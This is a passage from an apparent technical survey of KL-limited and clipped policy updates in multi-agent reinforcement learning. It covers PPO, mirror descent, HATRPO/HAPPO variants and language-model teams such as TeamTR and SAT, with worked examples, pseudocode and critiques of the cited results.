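over several passes through the batch. It then measures the average KL, d, and compares it with a target. If d is more than 1.5 times the target, β doubles. If d is less than the target divided by 1.5, β halves.

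The new β applies only to the next update, so it doesn't undo a step that was too large. Suppose the target is 0.01, β starts at 1, and both agents in the game maximize this objective exactly. Each moves from 0.1 to 0.474, at a KL of 0.33. Both have passed 0.4, where their preference reverses, and β has only risen to 2. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* reports that large deviations from the target were rare and that β adjusted quickly, but those experiments had one agent and a fixed environment.

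The rule also increases updates that are too small. When an agent has little to gain and its policy barely changes, β keeps halving until the policy starts to change again, so the target sets an approximate size for updates as well as limiting them.

The working version of DPO uses the same rule with two coefficients. Each of Su and Lu's agents maximizes

Lᵢ/N − β₁√KLᵢ − β₂KLᵢ

where KLᵢ is now an average over states. Both coefficients double or halve together, and each agent adjusts its own pair. The KL targets were 0.001 for simulated robots whose body parts were separate agents, 0.01 for simple movement tasks, 0.02 for StarCraft and 0.1 for a small random game.

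The square root makes this objective behave differently from PPO's. For a small step Δ in the two-agent game, √KL is about 2.36Δ, while the agent's half of the gain is 0.75Δ. Both are proportional to Δ, so the agent does not move unless β₁ is below about 0.32. If both coefficients start at 1, the agent does not move for the first two updates, and the rule halves the coefficients after each one. At 0.25, the best step takes the agent from 0.1 to about 0.52, at a KL of 0.40. Su and Lu's agents take gradient steps instead of maximizing exactly, which should soften such jumps, but the square root still favours updates that are either zero or large.

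### Clipping the ratio

PPO's better-known form has no KL term. For each stored action, the agent maximizes

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of the range.

With ε = 0.2 and p₁ = p₂ = 0.1 as before, agent 1's advantage is 1.35 for action 1 and −0.15 for action 0.

- Positive advantage: as the probability of action 1 rises from 0.1 to 0.12, its ratio reaches 1.2 and its term grows from 1.35 to 1.62. Above 0.12 the term stays at 1.62, so these samples stop contributing to the gradient.
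- Negative advantage: as the probability of action 0 falls from 0.9 to 0.72, its ratio reaches 0.8 and its term improves from −0.15 to −0.12. Below 0.72 the term is constant.

Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms lets the gradient reverse a change that moved a probability in the wrong direction. If the ratio of action 1 had fallen to 0.7, the unclipped term would be smaller, and the gradient would still push the action's probability back up.

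These two cases show why clipping does not strictly bound the policy change. The samples of action 1 stop raising p₁ at 0.12, but the samples of action 0 keep raising it until it reaches 0.28. The ratio for action 1 is then 2.8, far outside the clip range, and the KL is 0.098.

Probability ratios can also leave the clipping range in other ways. On the first gradient step every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect, and a large learning rate can move the policy arbitrarily far. Because states share network parameters, samples from one state can also change the action probabilities in another, even when the second state's own samples are clipped and contribute no gradient. Once a sample's gradient has been clipped to zero, that sample can't help bring its ratio back into the range.

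*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) proves that a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample has exactly the same gradient as clipping, and the two versions produced indistinguishable training curves on five simulated robot tasks. The coefficient is a step function that is zero inside the clipping range and jumps at the edge. If we estimate a sample's share of the KL as ratio − 1 − ln(ratio), the coefficient that cancels the advantage A is A × ratio/(ratio − 1), which is 8.1 for action 1 at a ratio of 1.2. This removes the incentive to move the ratio further without pushing it back.

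A smaller ε is not necessarily safer. In the single-agent analysis by Su and colleagues, the bound on the error from clipping is proportional to the KL budget divided by ε². Halving ε at the same KL budget therefore quadruples the bound, although the actual error need not increase.

### Ratios and divergences measured on StarCraft

In 2023, Sun and colleagues measured how well clipping limited changes to the policies of StarCraft agents. On a map with five agents, they recorded the largest and smallest own ratios. Ratios exceeded 1.2 with ε = 0.1 and reached 1.6 with ε = 0.3. The range widened with more epochs, but more slowly when ε was smaller.

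They also measured the average TV between old and new policies during the first round of actor updates, which ran for 100 epochs. With ε = 0.1, every average was below 0.2. Without clipping, the averages were spread almost evenly from 0 to 0.8. Clipping therefore greatly reduced the policy change, even though it did not keep the ratios within the nominal range of 1/1.1 to 1.1. Ratios within that range would have kept the TV below about 0.09.

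On maps with more agents, the sum of the agents' TVs at ε = 0.1 grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. This would happen if each agent's own TV stayed about the same, which is plausible because an agent's clipped objective does not depend on how many others are updating. The joint TV grows more slowly than the sum, as in the ten-agent example in the background section. These agents shared parameters, so the measurements may not apply exactly to agents with separate networks.

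### Stopping when the measured KL is too large

Early stopping works with any of these objectives. After each pass through the batch, the agent measures the KL between its old and new policies, and it skips the remaining passes once the KL exceeds a threshold. Sun and colleagues suggest a version that monitors the ratios, citing single-agent work in which it was more effective than clipping. They did not test it with several agents.

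Early stopping checks the KL after each pass, so the policy can exceed the limit before training stops. Suppose that p₁ starts at 0.1, each pass raises it by 0.02, and the threshold is 0.01. The KL is 0.002 after one pass, 0.007 after two and 0.015 after three, so the agent stops 50% over its limit. Saving the parameters before each pass and restoring the last acceptable set fixes this and adds little overhead.

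The KL measurement can also be wrong. The simplest estimate averages −ln(ratio) over the stored actions. When an action's probability moves from 0.1 to 0.148, the true KL is 0.010, but with 100 samples the estimate has a standard error of 0.013 and is often negative, which is impossible for a true KL. Averaging ratio − 1 − ln(ratio) has the same expected value, is never negative, and reduces the standard error to 0.0026. When there are only a few possible actions, the agent can do better by computing the KL from the full action probabilities in each stored state, which leaves only the error from sampling the states.

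That remaining error is easy to underestimate because the agent has just optimized its policy on the same states. Su and colleagues' guarantee assumes a limit on the true KL, and they warn that, without calibration, a measured KL below the threshold does not establish that the true KL is below it.

### Mirror descent: an update in closed form

Suppose that an agent could set its action probabilities in every state directly. If it maximizes its average advantage minus (1/η) KL(new, old), the solution is

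π_new(a|s) = π_old(a|s) × exp(ηA(s, a))/Z(s)

where η is the step size and Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the mirror descent update. To derive it, differentiate the objective with respect to each new probability. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, all these derivatives have to equal the same constant:

A(s, a) − (1/η)[ln(π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s)) + 1] = constant

Rearranging shows that each action's log ratio is ηA plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the update. Belousov and Peters (2017) derive this update in *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* as one case of a general formula for many divergences. They call 1/η a temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, the agent picks the best action, and as it grows, the update changes the policy less and less.

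With two actions, the log-odds rise by η times the difference between the advantages. In the game, η = 0.3 raises agent 1's log-odds by 0.45 and moves p₁ from 0.1 to 0.148, at a KL of 0.010. When the difference shrinks to 0.05, the log-odds move by only 0.015, so the agents take smaller steps near p₂ = 0.4, where TRPO would still take full-sized ones. The drawback is that the step size depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward were ten times as large, the same η would change the log-odds ten times as much.

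An exact mirror update does obey a limit in every state. If the estimated advantages of different actions in a state differ by at most W, a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, gives

KL(old, new) ≤ η²W²/8

so η = √(8δ)/W keeps the KL within δ everywhere, however wrong the critic is. In the game W is 1.5, and δ = 0.01 requires η of about 0.19.

The guarantee does not carry over to neural network policies, because a network cannot set the probabilities in each state separately. The agent has to approximate the update with gradient steps on sampled data. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, a method for training teams of language models, divide the resulting error into parts due to clipping, finite samples, the critic and the optimization itself.

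### Which KL, and over which states

TRPO and the original PPO penalty use KL(old, new), while mirror descent uses KL(new, old). *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) presents a PPO-style penalty with KL(new, old), so readers cannot infer the order from the label "PPO" alone.

The two orders differ mostly for rare actions. A limit of 0.01 on KL(old, new) lets an action with probability 0.001 become more than thirteen times as likely (as noted in the background section), while the same limit on KL(new, old) allows a factor of about eight. But the limit on KL(new, old) also lets an agent drop an action of probability 0.0099, which no finite limit on KL(old, new) permits. Either change would barely affect the other agents at first, since the TV is about 0.01 in each case. But an agent that drops an action collects no more data on it, so it cannot find out if the action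 becomes valuable after its teammates change their policies.

KL(new, old) is also harder to estimate. It is an average over the new policy's actions, so the agent has to weight its stored actions by the ratio.

The choice of states matters more. The guarantees in the previous section hold only if the limit is met in every state, whereas TRPO, the PPO penalty and DPO control an average over states. An average limit of 0.01 allows a KL of 1 in a state that makes up 1% of the batch, provided the policy is unchanged elsewhere. Such a state usually stays rare for a lone agent, but other agents' updates can make it common. If it rises to 20% of visits, the average KL over the new distribution of states is 0.2, twenty times the limit.

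Schulman and colleagues compared a KL limit at the worst state with a limit on the average KL across states. They used cart-pole balancing, the only one of their tasks where the worst-state limit was tractable. Learning was somewhat slower with the worst-state limit, but the results were otherwise similar. The policy had six parameters, and no other agents were changing which states it encountered, so the test provides little evidence about independent learners.

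### The previous policy or a fixed reference

All the limits so far compare the new policy with the one just before it. Many systems also penalize the KL divergence between the new policy and a fixed reference, such as the model at the start of training. The formulas are almost the same, but limiting the change from the previous policy slows learning, while penalizing divergence from a fixed reference also changes the final policy.

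*Divergence-Regularized Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (Su and Lu, 2022) subtracts ω ln(π(a|s)/ρ(a|s)) from each reward, where ρ is a comparison policy, so the average penalty is ω times KL(π, ρ). If ρ is the previous joint policy, keeping that policy incurs no penalty and gives the old return. The best new policy must therefore achieve at least the old return after the penalty is subtracted. Since the KL penalty is never negative, the true return never falls, and the penalty disappears as the policies settle. In practice, the paper uses a moving average of the policy as ρ. If ρ is fixed, the penalty remains, and the team ends at the best policy for a modified problem.

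That argument requires exact maximization over joint policies, which independent learners cannot do, but the same contrast appears when they learn. Suppose two independent agents in the game start at p₁ = 0.1 and p₂ = 0.11 and make mirror updates with η = 1. If each agent uses its own previous policy as the reference, the small difference between them grows. After seven updates, p₁ is about 0.001 and p₂ is 0.99, for an expected reward of 1.98. With the same coefficient and a fixed reference that plays 1 with probability 0.1, both agents settle at 0.217, for an expected reward of 0.63.

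A penalty can be used deliberately to change where learning ends up. Xie and colleagues use an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness and amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference, to give their agents a single stable outcome instead of several. In their small example, two players earn 1 for matching on one action, 0.7 for matching on the other and nothing otherwise. This game has three equilibria when the bonus coefficient is small and only one when it exceeds about 0.26. The expected reward falls as the coefficient rises.

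DICE monitors both distances when it fine-tunes language models. If the KL to a snapshot from the start of the current update passes its threshold, it stops training on that batch. If the KL to the original pretrained model exceeds a separate limit, it rejects the update. Xie and colleagues found that a KL to the snapshot above 0.05 reliably indicated overshooting, and that a KL to the pretrained model above 0.3 indicated drift out of the stable range. They recommend both values as conservative thresholds, based mainly on work with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters that share a centralized critic during training. They also note that a low KL is necessary but not sufficient for their stability condition.

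Neither number transfers directly to other problems. In the two-agent game, with a limit of 0.3 on KL(reference, new), an agent that starts by playing 1 with probability 0.1 could never play it more than about 46% of the time. The team could then never reach either of its best outcomes, however small the individual updates were.

### Pseudocode for an independent agent

Each agent runs its own copy of the procedure below, which combines a KL penalty with early stopping. The agent checks the KL on states held out from training, and a looser limit, δ_max, applies to the largest KL at any of those states. The penalty's target is an average KL of δ/1.5, so PPO's rule doubles β exactly when the average exceeds δ. If the first pass already exceeds a limit, the agent halves its learning rate, because the penalty has zero gradient at the old policy and cannot restrain the first gradient step.

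```
Inputs: policy π, critic V̂, limits δ and δ_max,
        coefficient β, learning rate, number of epochs K

repeat:
    run π alongside the other agents
    store own states (or histories), actions and rewards
    fit V̂ towards r + γV̂(s′)
    A ← r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s) for each stored action
    π_old ← copy of π
    set aside a tenth of the stored states for checking

    for epoch = 1 to K:
        π_safe ← copy of π
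        for each minibatch of the remaining data:
            ratio ← π(a|s) / π_old(a|s)
            take a gradient step on π to increase the average of
                ratio × A − β × KL(π_old, π)
        d     ← average KL(π_old, π) over the set-aside states
        worst ← largest KL(π_old, π) over the set-aside states
        if d > δ or worst > δ_max:
            π ← π_safe
            if epoch = 1: halve the learning rate
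            leave the epoch loop

    if d > δ or worst > δ_max: β ← 2β
    else if d < δ/2.25:        β ← β/2
    discard the batch
```

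## Dividing the limit among agents and updating them in turn

The procedure above gives every agent its own KL limit. Since KL adds up across agents that draw their actions independently, N agents with a limit of δ each can change their joint policy by up to Nδ in one round. To keep the joint KL below a total D, a designer therefore has to divide D among the agents. Alternatively, the agents can update one after another, so that each can respond to the changes earlier agents made. Most methods of either kind need information that an independent learner doesn't have.

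### Equal shares

An equal split gives each of the N agents a limit of D/N. The agents only need to agree on D and know N, so they can still learn independently. But each share shrinks as the team grows. With D = 0.02, two agents get 0.01 each, and an agent that plays 1 with probability 0.1 can raise that probability to 0.148. With 27 agents, each share is about 0.0007, and the same agent can raise the probability only to 0.112.

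Li and colleagues describe a group of three agents for which dividing the limit equally works poorly. Agents i and j affect each other, but agent k is independent of both. If the total limit D is 0.03, each agent gets 0.01. Limiting k's updates does not make the environments of i and j more stationary, yet k gets a third of the total limit. They call the limits on i and j "insufficient" and the limit on k "excessive", and they name the problem the trust-region decomposition dilemma.

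Li and colleagues suggest that it arises because the sum of the agents' own divergences differs, perhaps enormously, from the joint divergence. For independent actors, however, the two are equal, whether or not k's changes affect any other agent. The paper's own Theorem 3 uses this equality to turn the joint limit into a limit on the sum.

The theorem then treats the limit on the sum as equivalent to separate limits that add up to it, but for any fixed split, the separate limits are stricter. If two agents each have a limit of 0.01, KLs of 0.015 and 0.005 satisfy the joint limit of 0.02, but the first exceeds its separate limit. The problem is therefore how to divide the joint limit among the agents, because the joint KL counts all changes alike, even though some disturb the other agents more and some bring larger gains.

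We can work out the best split if only the gains matter. For small limits, agent i's best separate gain is about σᵢ√(2δᵢ), where σᵢ is the standard deviation of its own advantages. The sum of these gains is largest when each share is proportional to σᵢ²:

δᵢ = D × σᵢ²/(σ₁² + … + σ_N²)

If one of three agents has nothing to gain and the other two have equal σ, splitting the limit equally achieves 18% less than splitting it in proportion to σᵢ². Agents can reach the same proportions without communicating if they all use mirror descent with the same step size η. Agent i's KL is then about η²σᵢ²/2, so agents with more to gain move further. However, nobody controls the total KL, because it depends on every agent's σ.

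### MAMT: learning the limits

Li and colleagues instead base the split on how strongly the agents depend on one another. Their algorithm, MAMT, aims to keep learning approximately δ-stationary, in the sense defined earlier, by adjusting each agent's limit during training:

1. **Critics.** Each agent has a critic that takes in all agents' observations and actions.
2. **Coordination coefficients.** For each pair, the algorithm compares agent i's critic value with and without agent j's action. A softmax function turns the differences into positive weights that sum to 1, and the algorithm sets weights below a threshold to zero.
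3. **Predicted actions.** The algorithm measures non-stationarity for agent i with the proxy described earlier, the gap between i's predictions of the others' actions and their actual policies. It weights the KL for each agent j by the coefficient and sums over all j.
4. **Trust-region network.** A graph neural network takes in each agent's observation, action and current limit, passes information between agents according to the coefficients, and outputs estimated divergences. Training pushes the sum of these estimates towards the total from step 3.
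5. **Adaptive limits.** The algorithm changes the limits by gradient ascent on the agents' values minus the estimated divergences. It adds a penalty if the limits exceed the joint total. The network takes more gradient steps than the limits do, so that it can keep up with them.
6. **Policy updates.** Each agent takes mirror descent steps with a KL penalty whose coefficient is 1/δᵢ.

The last step makes δᵢ a step size rather than a cap on KL. In the two-agent game, an exact mirror update with δᵢ = 0.01 moves agent 1's log-odds by 0.015. The resulting KL is about 0.00001, a thousandth of the nominal limit. This may be why Li and colleagues can plot their learned limits on an axis that runs up to 100, since a KL cap that large would do nothing.

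The coefficients also work poorly in the case that motivated them. Agent k's critic value does not depend on i or j, so both differences are zero. If the softmax runs over the other agents, as the notation suggests, it gives each a weight of one half, and k appears to depend equally on two agents that do not affect it. If j acts on something that i cannot see, i's predictions also stay wrong, so the non-stationarity measured in step 3 stays positive even after every policy has stopped changing.

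### Letting agents take turns

Suppose agent 1 updates first in the two-agent game where both start at 0.1. As before, it switches to always playing 1. Agent 2 then evaluates its actions against the new agent 1. Action 1 would earn −1 and action 0 would earn 2, so agent 2 switches to 0. The team now earns 2, the highest reward in the game, whereas it earned −1 when both agents switched at once.

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built two algorithms on this idea. Their starting point is an identity. Let Q(s, a₁) be the expected return when agent 1 takes a₁ and agent 2 follows its old policy. Agent 2's advantage, given a₁, is then

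A₂(s, a₁, a₂) = Q(s, a₁, a₂) − Q(s, a₁)

Adding agent 1's advantage, Q(s, a₁) − V(s), cancels the middle term and leaves the joint advantage. For N agents the same cancellation gives

A(s, a₁, …, a_N) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂) + … + A_N(s, a₁, …, a_N)

In the game, agent 1's advantage for action 1 is 1.7 − 0.35 = 1.35. Given that choice, agent 2's advantage for action 0 is 2 − 1.7 = 0.3. These sum to 1.65, the joint advantage of (1, 0). If each agent in turn finds an action with a positive advantage given the earlier choices, the joint action must have a positive advantage. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that the identity holds in any cooperative Markov game and for any order of agents. It does not require the reward to split into one part per agent.

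The guarantee follows by combining the identity with the single-agent bound for the joint policy:

J(new) − J(old) ≥ Σ [Lₘ − 4γM/(1 − γ)² × KLₘ]

Here Lₘ is agent m's surrogate gain, measured after the agents before it have updated, and KLₘ is the largest KL divergence between its old and new policies in any state. An agent can always make its own bracket zero by keeping its old policy, so if every agent maximizes its bracket, the return never falls. Unlike in the DPO bound, keeping the old policy is not the best choice when an agent could gain by changing it. The penalty for interactions between agents, which appears in the bound for simultaneous updates, is also unnecessary because each Lₘ already includes the interaction with the agents that updated earlier.

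The algorithms are HATRPO and HAPPO, the heterogeneous-agent versions of TRPO and PPO. In each round the agents update in a random order. HATRPO gives every agent the same limit δ on its average KL, while HAPPO clips each agent's own ratio instead. Kuba and colleagues derived both as approximations to the procedure with the guarantee. *Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning* (2022) later strengthened their theoretical justification by showing that both fit a general template whose members improve monotonically and converge to a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

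Turn-taking helps even when a KL limit keeps the steps small. Suppose both agents take full TRPO steps with δ = 0.01, starting from a probability of 0.1. If they update simultaneously, both reach about 0.395 after five rounds and 0.465 after six. Each then prefers action 0, so both step back, and they keep oscillating around 0.4 with a reward of about 0.8. If they take turns, agent 1 reaches 0.465 in the sixth round, and agent 2 responds by lowering its probability. Their probabilities then move apart, and the reward approaches 2. Turn-taking breaks the symmetry between the agents, though a small initial difference between them could also do so.

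A Nash equilibrium need not be the best outcome. Two agents that each play 1 with probability exactly 0.4 are in equilibrium, and exact sequential updates would leave them there. Le and Ta call it an open question whether trust-region methods with independent actors can reach the best joint policy.

### Dividing a budget by expected gain

HATRPO gives every agent the same limit, so it also has the allocation problem. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (Shek, Shi and Tokekar, 2026; first released in 2025) replaces the separate limits with a total limit for the whole team and proposes two ways to divide it.

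HATRPO-G is greedy. Every agent that has not yet updated computes a trial update within the remaining budget, and the algorithm scores it by its surrogate gain divided by its KL. The agent with the highest score keeps its update, the algorithm subtracts the KL from the budget, and the others try again. HATRPO-W borrows a formula called water-filling, which engineers use to divide transmission power among noisy channels. Agent i gets

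δᵢ = max(0, Uᵢ/λ − 1)

where Uᵢ is the agent's expected gain, and the algorithm adjusts λ until the shares add up to the total.

In practice, both rules give one agent nearly the whole KL budget. A TRPO step normally uses all the KL it is allowed, so the first agent that HATRPO-G selects leaves little for the others. In HATRPO-W, the budgets are tiny compared with the 1 in the formula. With a total of 0.0005, the agent with the largest U gets the whole budget unless another agent's U is within about 0.05% of it. This fits Shek and colleagues' report that HATRPO-G concentrates the budget on a few agents, while HATRPO-W alternates between agents, updating agent 3, then agent 4, then agent 3 again.

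The definition of U is also a problem. Shek and colleagues define it as the agent's average advantage under its old policy, but that average is zero for every agent because of how advantages are defined. Their program must use some other score, since otherwise no agent would receive a share of the limit.

For small steps, giving the whole KL limit to one agent is often worse than splitting it equally. If three agents have equal σ, the equal split gains 1.73 times as much. With two agents, the winner-takes-all rule is better only if one agent's σ is less than about 41% of the other's. This calculation ignores the possibility that a large step by a single agent may move the team away from a poor local optimum.

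Shek and colleagues tested for that in a game where two players each choose a number between 0 and 7. The players start near a low peak in the reward, and a higher peak lies near (5, 5). HATRPO stayed at the low peak, while both new methods reached the high one. In another game, each agent plays 0 or 1, and the team earns its top reward of 1.5 only if everyone plays 1. With four agents, both new methods reached 99% of the top reward in fewer steps than HATRPO. The remaining tests used Multi-Agent MuJoCo, in which separate agents control the joints of one simulated robot. The robots were an ant, a half-cheetah, a hopper and a walker, each divided among two to eight agents.

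HATRPO-G improved final performance by 25.2% and HATRPO-W by 22.5% over the original HATRPO, which had the same total KL limit but divided it equally among the agents. The standard deviation of HATRPO-G's results was 39% larger than that of HATRPO-W's. Shek and colleagues used five random seeds and KL thresholds between 0.00005 and 0.001 for the robots, and ten seeds for the games. Training took about as long as with the original HATRPO, even with 100 agents.

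The theoretical support for HATRPO-G is weaker than its experimental results. A lemma guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible surrogate gain, but only if the gains have diminishing returns, meaning that each agent's update adds less after others have updated. In many coordination problems, an update adds more after others have updated. For example, in the game that gives a reward of 1.5 when everyone plays 1, the last agent benefits from switching to 1 only after the others have switched.

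### Reusing one batch for every agent

If each agent waits for new data before its turn, a round with N agents takes N batches. HATRPO and HAPPO avoid this by collecting one batch per round and reweighting it. Agent m multiplies the joint advantage by its own ratio and the ratios of all the agents that have already updated.

In the two-agent game, agent 1's probability of playing action 1 rises from 0.1 to 1, so its ratio is 10 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. Agent 2 therefore ignores the 900 of 1,000 stored rounds in which agent 1 played 0 and counts each of the other 100 ten times, which reduces the effective sample size to 100. Its estimate for its own action 1 is correct on average but uses only the ten rounds in which both agents played 1.

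This reweighting corrects only the current step's actions, because the stored advantages still assume that every agent follows its old policy afterwards. *Order Matters* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with agent-by-agent policy optimization (A2PO). When A2PO computes an agent's advantage, it multiplies the contribution of each later step by the joint ratio of the agents that have already updated, capped at 1. Wang and colleagues use this correction to derive a bound for each agent's update, whereas HAPPO's guarantee covers only the whole round. The bound includes the largest remaining error in the corrected advantages, so it is useful only if that error is small.

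The order of updates affects the bound. Each agent's penalty includes its own policy change multiplied by the sum of its own and all earlier agents' changes, so agents that update earlier have smaller penalties. If all changes are equal, the penalties for 27 agents add up to 378 units, compared with 729 if each penalty included all agents' changes. A2PO chooses the order with a partly greedy rule and adapts the clipping range, while HATRPO and HAPPO pick the order at random.

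Wang and colleagues also compare their bound with one for MAPPO, whose agents update simultaneously. They give MAPPO a penalty of 4M/(1 − γ) times the sum of the agents' TVs. This penalty is at least twice the largest possible gain. The comparison makes simultaneous updates look worse than they are, because the interaction bound derived earlier gives them a penalty that shrinks with the square of the step size.

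Coordinated PPO, by Wu and colleagues, updates all agents simultaneously but includes the other agents' ratios in each agent's objective. It clips the product of those ratios, multiplies the result by the agent's own ratio, and clips again. Le and Ta point out that the method includes all other agents, not only those updated earlier, because its agents share parameters, so one gradient step changes them all.

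### Variance that grows along the queue

The agents at the end of the queue pay most for reusing a batch, because they multiply the most ratios. Le and Ta prove how bad this can get in a game with one state, an even number of agents and two actions. The team earns 1 if at least half the agents play 1, and −1 otherwise. All agents start by choosing at random and update in turn, with a KL penalty, on the same sampled joint advantage. They therefore tend to favour the same action, and their ratios compound. For the mth agent, the second moment of the earlier agents' joint ratio is at least

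1.5^(m−1)/2

For the 17th agent this is about 328, so 1,000 samples would be worth about three.

Le and Ta then measured the variance in HAPPO on Multi-Agent MuJoCo, scaling the advantages so that the first agent's had a standard deviation of 1. During training, the variance peaked at about 10 for a walker with six agents, about 100 for an ant with eight, and more than a million for a humanoid with 17. These peaks were not typical values, and Le and Ta note that not every high-variance update did harm. The random update order also spreads the noise among the agents, since none is always last.

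The proposed remedy is to cap the product of the earlier agents' ratios at 1, which keeps the variance of the weighted advantage below M² for any number of agents. The cap also introduces bias, because the weighting no longer fully accounts for the earlier agents' policy changes.

Suppose agent 1 has raised its probability of action 1 from 0.1 to 0.2 in the two-agent game. The cap reduces its ratio for action 1 from 2 to 1 and leaves its ratio for action 0 at 0.89. Agent 2's estimated preference for action 1 is then 1.3, whereas the correct figure is 1.0 and ignoring agent 1's update would give 1.5. After a larger step, the estimate can have the wrong sign. If agent 1's new probability is between 0.4 and 0.85, agent 2 should prefer action 0, but the capped objective still gives a preference for action 1.

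A KL limit prevents such jumps, so the cap and the limit work well together. Le and Ta prove an improvement bound in which the cap adds a penalty for each pair of agents, proportional to the product of their policy changes. This brings back an interaction penalty like the one for simultaneous updates. They also prove that the team approaches a Nash equilibrium, with an error that halves when the number of rounds quadruples. This second proof requires the KL in reverse order, KL(new, old).

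In experiments with at least three seeds per task, the capped version of HATRPO beat the original on all nine MuJoCo tasks and all three StarCraft maps. The capped HAPPO was the best method overall on MuJoCo and on two of the StarCraft maps. On the map with 27 agents, the capped HAPPO was stable, unlike the original, but MAPPO did slightly better than both. MAPPO uses only each agent's own ratio, so it never has this variance problem. When Le and Ta halved the number of parallel simulations, which makes every estimate noisier, the capped HAPPO beat the original on five of six tasks.

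Agents can avoid the ratios if each one sees the earlier agents' actions before it acts. Le and Ta mention the Multi-Agent Transformer as an example. However, the agents can then no longer act separately, so most teams with only local information cannot use this method.

### Fresh and cached data in teams of language models

Language models in a team often take turns writing messages in a shared text, so updating one model changes what the others read. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when such a team updates its models in turn but reuses rollouts (recorded conversations) from before the first update.

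Suppose each of N models updates once, with a limit of δ on its average KL. If the partly updated team produces fresh rollouts before each update, the penalty in the improvement bound is

√2 γM/(1 − γ)² × N√δ

Apart from this, the bound subtracts only a term for errors in the advantage estimates. If the team reuses its original rollouts, each model's penalty also includes the √δ of every model before it, and the total becomes

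√2 γM/(1 − γ)² × N(N + 1)/2 × √δ

The factor rises from 3 to 6 with three models and from 8 to 36 with eight.

Both penalties are first order in the size of the step, which causes the same problem as in the bounds of Sun and colleagues and of Su and Lu. One update can gain at most M√(2δ)/(1 − γ), and its penalty with fresh rollouts is γ/(1 − γ) times that, so neither bound can guarantee an improvement for γ above 1/2. Xie and colleagues recommend treating their calculated bound as a training diagnostic rather than a literal guarantee. The comparison between N and N² still holds if we keep the second factor of the policy change, since √δ then becomes δ in both penalties.

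The quadratic growth depends on limiting KL only on average across states. An average limit lets each model change a lot in the states where it writes, and these changes accumulate. If the limit held in every state, the team's KL in any state would never exceed δ, however many models had updated, because only one model writes at a time. The penalty for cached rollouts would then grow only in proportion to N.

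The measured growth rates are close to those in the theorem. Xie and colleagues trained teams of 1.7-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems, varying the team size. They compared each surrogate computed from cached rollouts with the same surrogate computed from fresh ones. The gap grew as the number of models to the power 1.94 with cached rollouts, and to the power 1.07 with TeamTR, which collects fresh rollouts before every update. With eight models, TeamTR reached 87.9% accuracy, compared with 58.7% for the team that reused rollouts.

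The main experiments used three models that wrote in a fixed rotation, with separate parameters and δ = 0.01. The benchmarks covered mathematics, logic, planning and asking for missing information. TeamTR beat single-agent and sequential baselines by 7.1% on average. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the method from a team of three models with 8 billion parameters each:

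| Version | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Full TeamTR | 88.1% |
| Adaptive KL penalty only | 84.9% |
| Fresh rollouts after every second update | 79.3% |
| Cached rollouts | 71.1% |
| No KL limit | 68.3% |

Removing the KL limit hurt performance slightly more than removing the fresh rollouts, so they did not make up for unlimited steps. The full method used 11.1% more tokens than the version with cached rollouts. That increase is surprisingly small for a method that collects data before every update, which suggests that TeamTR spreads a similar number of rollouts over more batches.

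*SAT* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a closely related method and proves a bound whose penalty also grows as N√δ. The theory evaluates each update on data from the partly updated team, but the algorithm collects rollouts only at the start of each round and corrects them with joint ratios capped at 1, much as A2PO does. The N√δ penalty doesn't include the resulting bias, which appears in a separate error term. SAT enforces the limit more strictly than TeamTR. It checks a high quantile of the KL across states instead of the average, and shrinks the update if that quantile is too large.

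SAT's main empirical result is hard to interpret because the paper reports conflicting scores. According to the abstract, a team of three 4-billion-parameter models beats a single 32-billion-parameter model by 3.9% on average on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. In the results table, the small team scores 86.3% and 76.7%, and the large model scores 81.4% and 72.9%. But the text attributes the small team's scores to a team of larger Llama models and lists 70.3% and 63.4% for the small team, which would put it behind the large model.

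### What the agents have to share

Of the approaches here, only equal shares and a common penalty coefficient leave agents fully independent. Turn-taking with fresh data also needs a schedule. While the other agents' policies are fixed, the learning agent faces a fixed environment, so its own ratio and a decentralized critic are enough. Agents that follow a schedule can still meet Jiang and colleagues' strict definition of fully decentralized learning, as they do in MA2QL, the turn-taking form of Q-learning. TeamTR nearly meets it, since each update needs only the model's own token probabilities and the team's reward, but its models read one another's messages.

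The remaining methods train agents centrally, even when the agents act separately after training. In SAT, "coordinator-free" means that no central controller directs the team, but the agents still use a common batch and one another's ratios.

| Method | Order of updates | What an agent needs besides its own data |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Simultaneous | The total and the number of agents |
| Common penalty coefficient | Simultaneous | The coefficient |
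| Turn-taking with fresh data | In turn | A schedule |
| TeamTR | In turn | A schedule, the shared text and the team's reward |
| MAMT | Simultaneous | All agents' observations, actions and policies |
| Coordinated PPO | Simultaneous | All agents' ratios and shared parameters |
| HATRPO and HAPPO, with or without the cap | In turn | The joint advantage and earlier agents' ratios |
| HATRPO-W and HATRPO-G | In turn | The same, plus every agent's expected gain |
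| A2PO | In turn | The joint advantage and earlier agents' ratios at every step |
| SAT | In turn | A common batch and earlier agents' ratios |

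## What smoother updates cost in speed, and what they cannot fix

A smaller KL limit makes each update safer, but the agents need more updates to reach the same policy. Each update needs fresh data, so a smaller limit means more interaction with the environment.

### Counting the updates

When one of two actions has probability p, a small change Δ in that probability has a KL of about Δ²/(2p(1 − p)). The square root of twice the KL, Δ/√(p(1 − p)), behaves like a length. Adding it up along a path of small updates gives the Fisher–Rao distance between the first policy and the last:

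D = 2 arcsin √p_end − 2 arcsin √p_start

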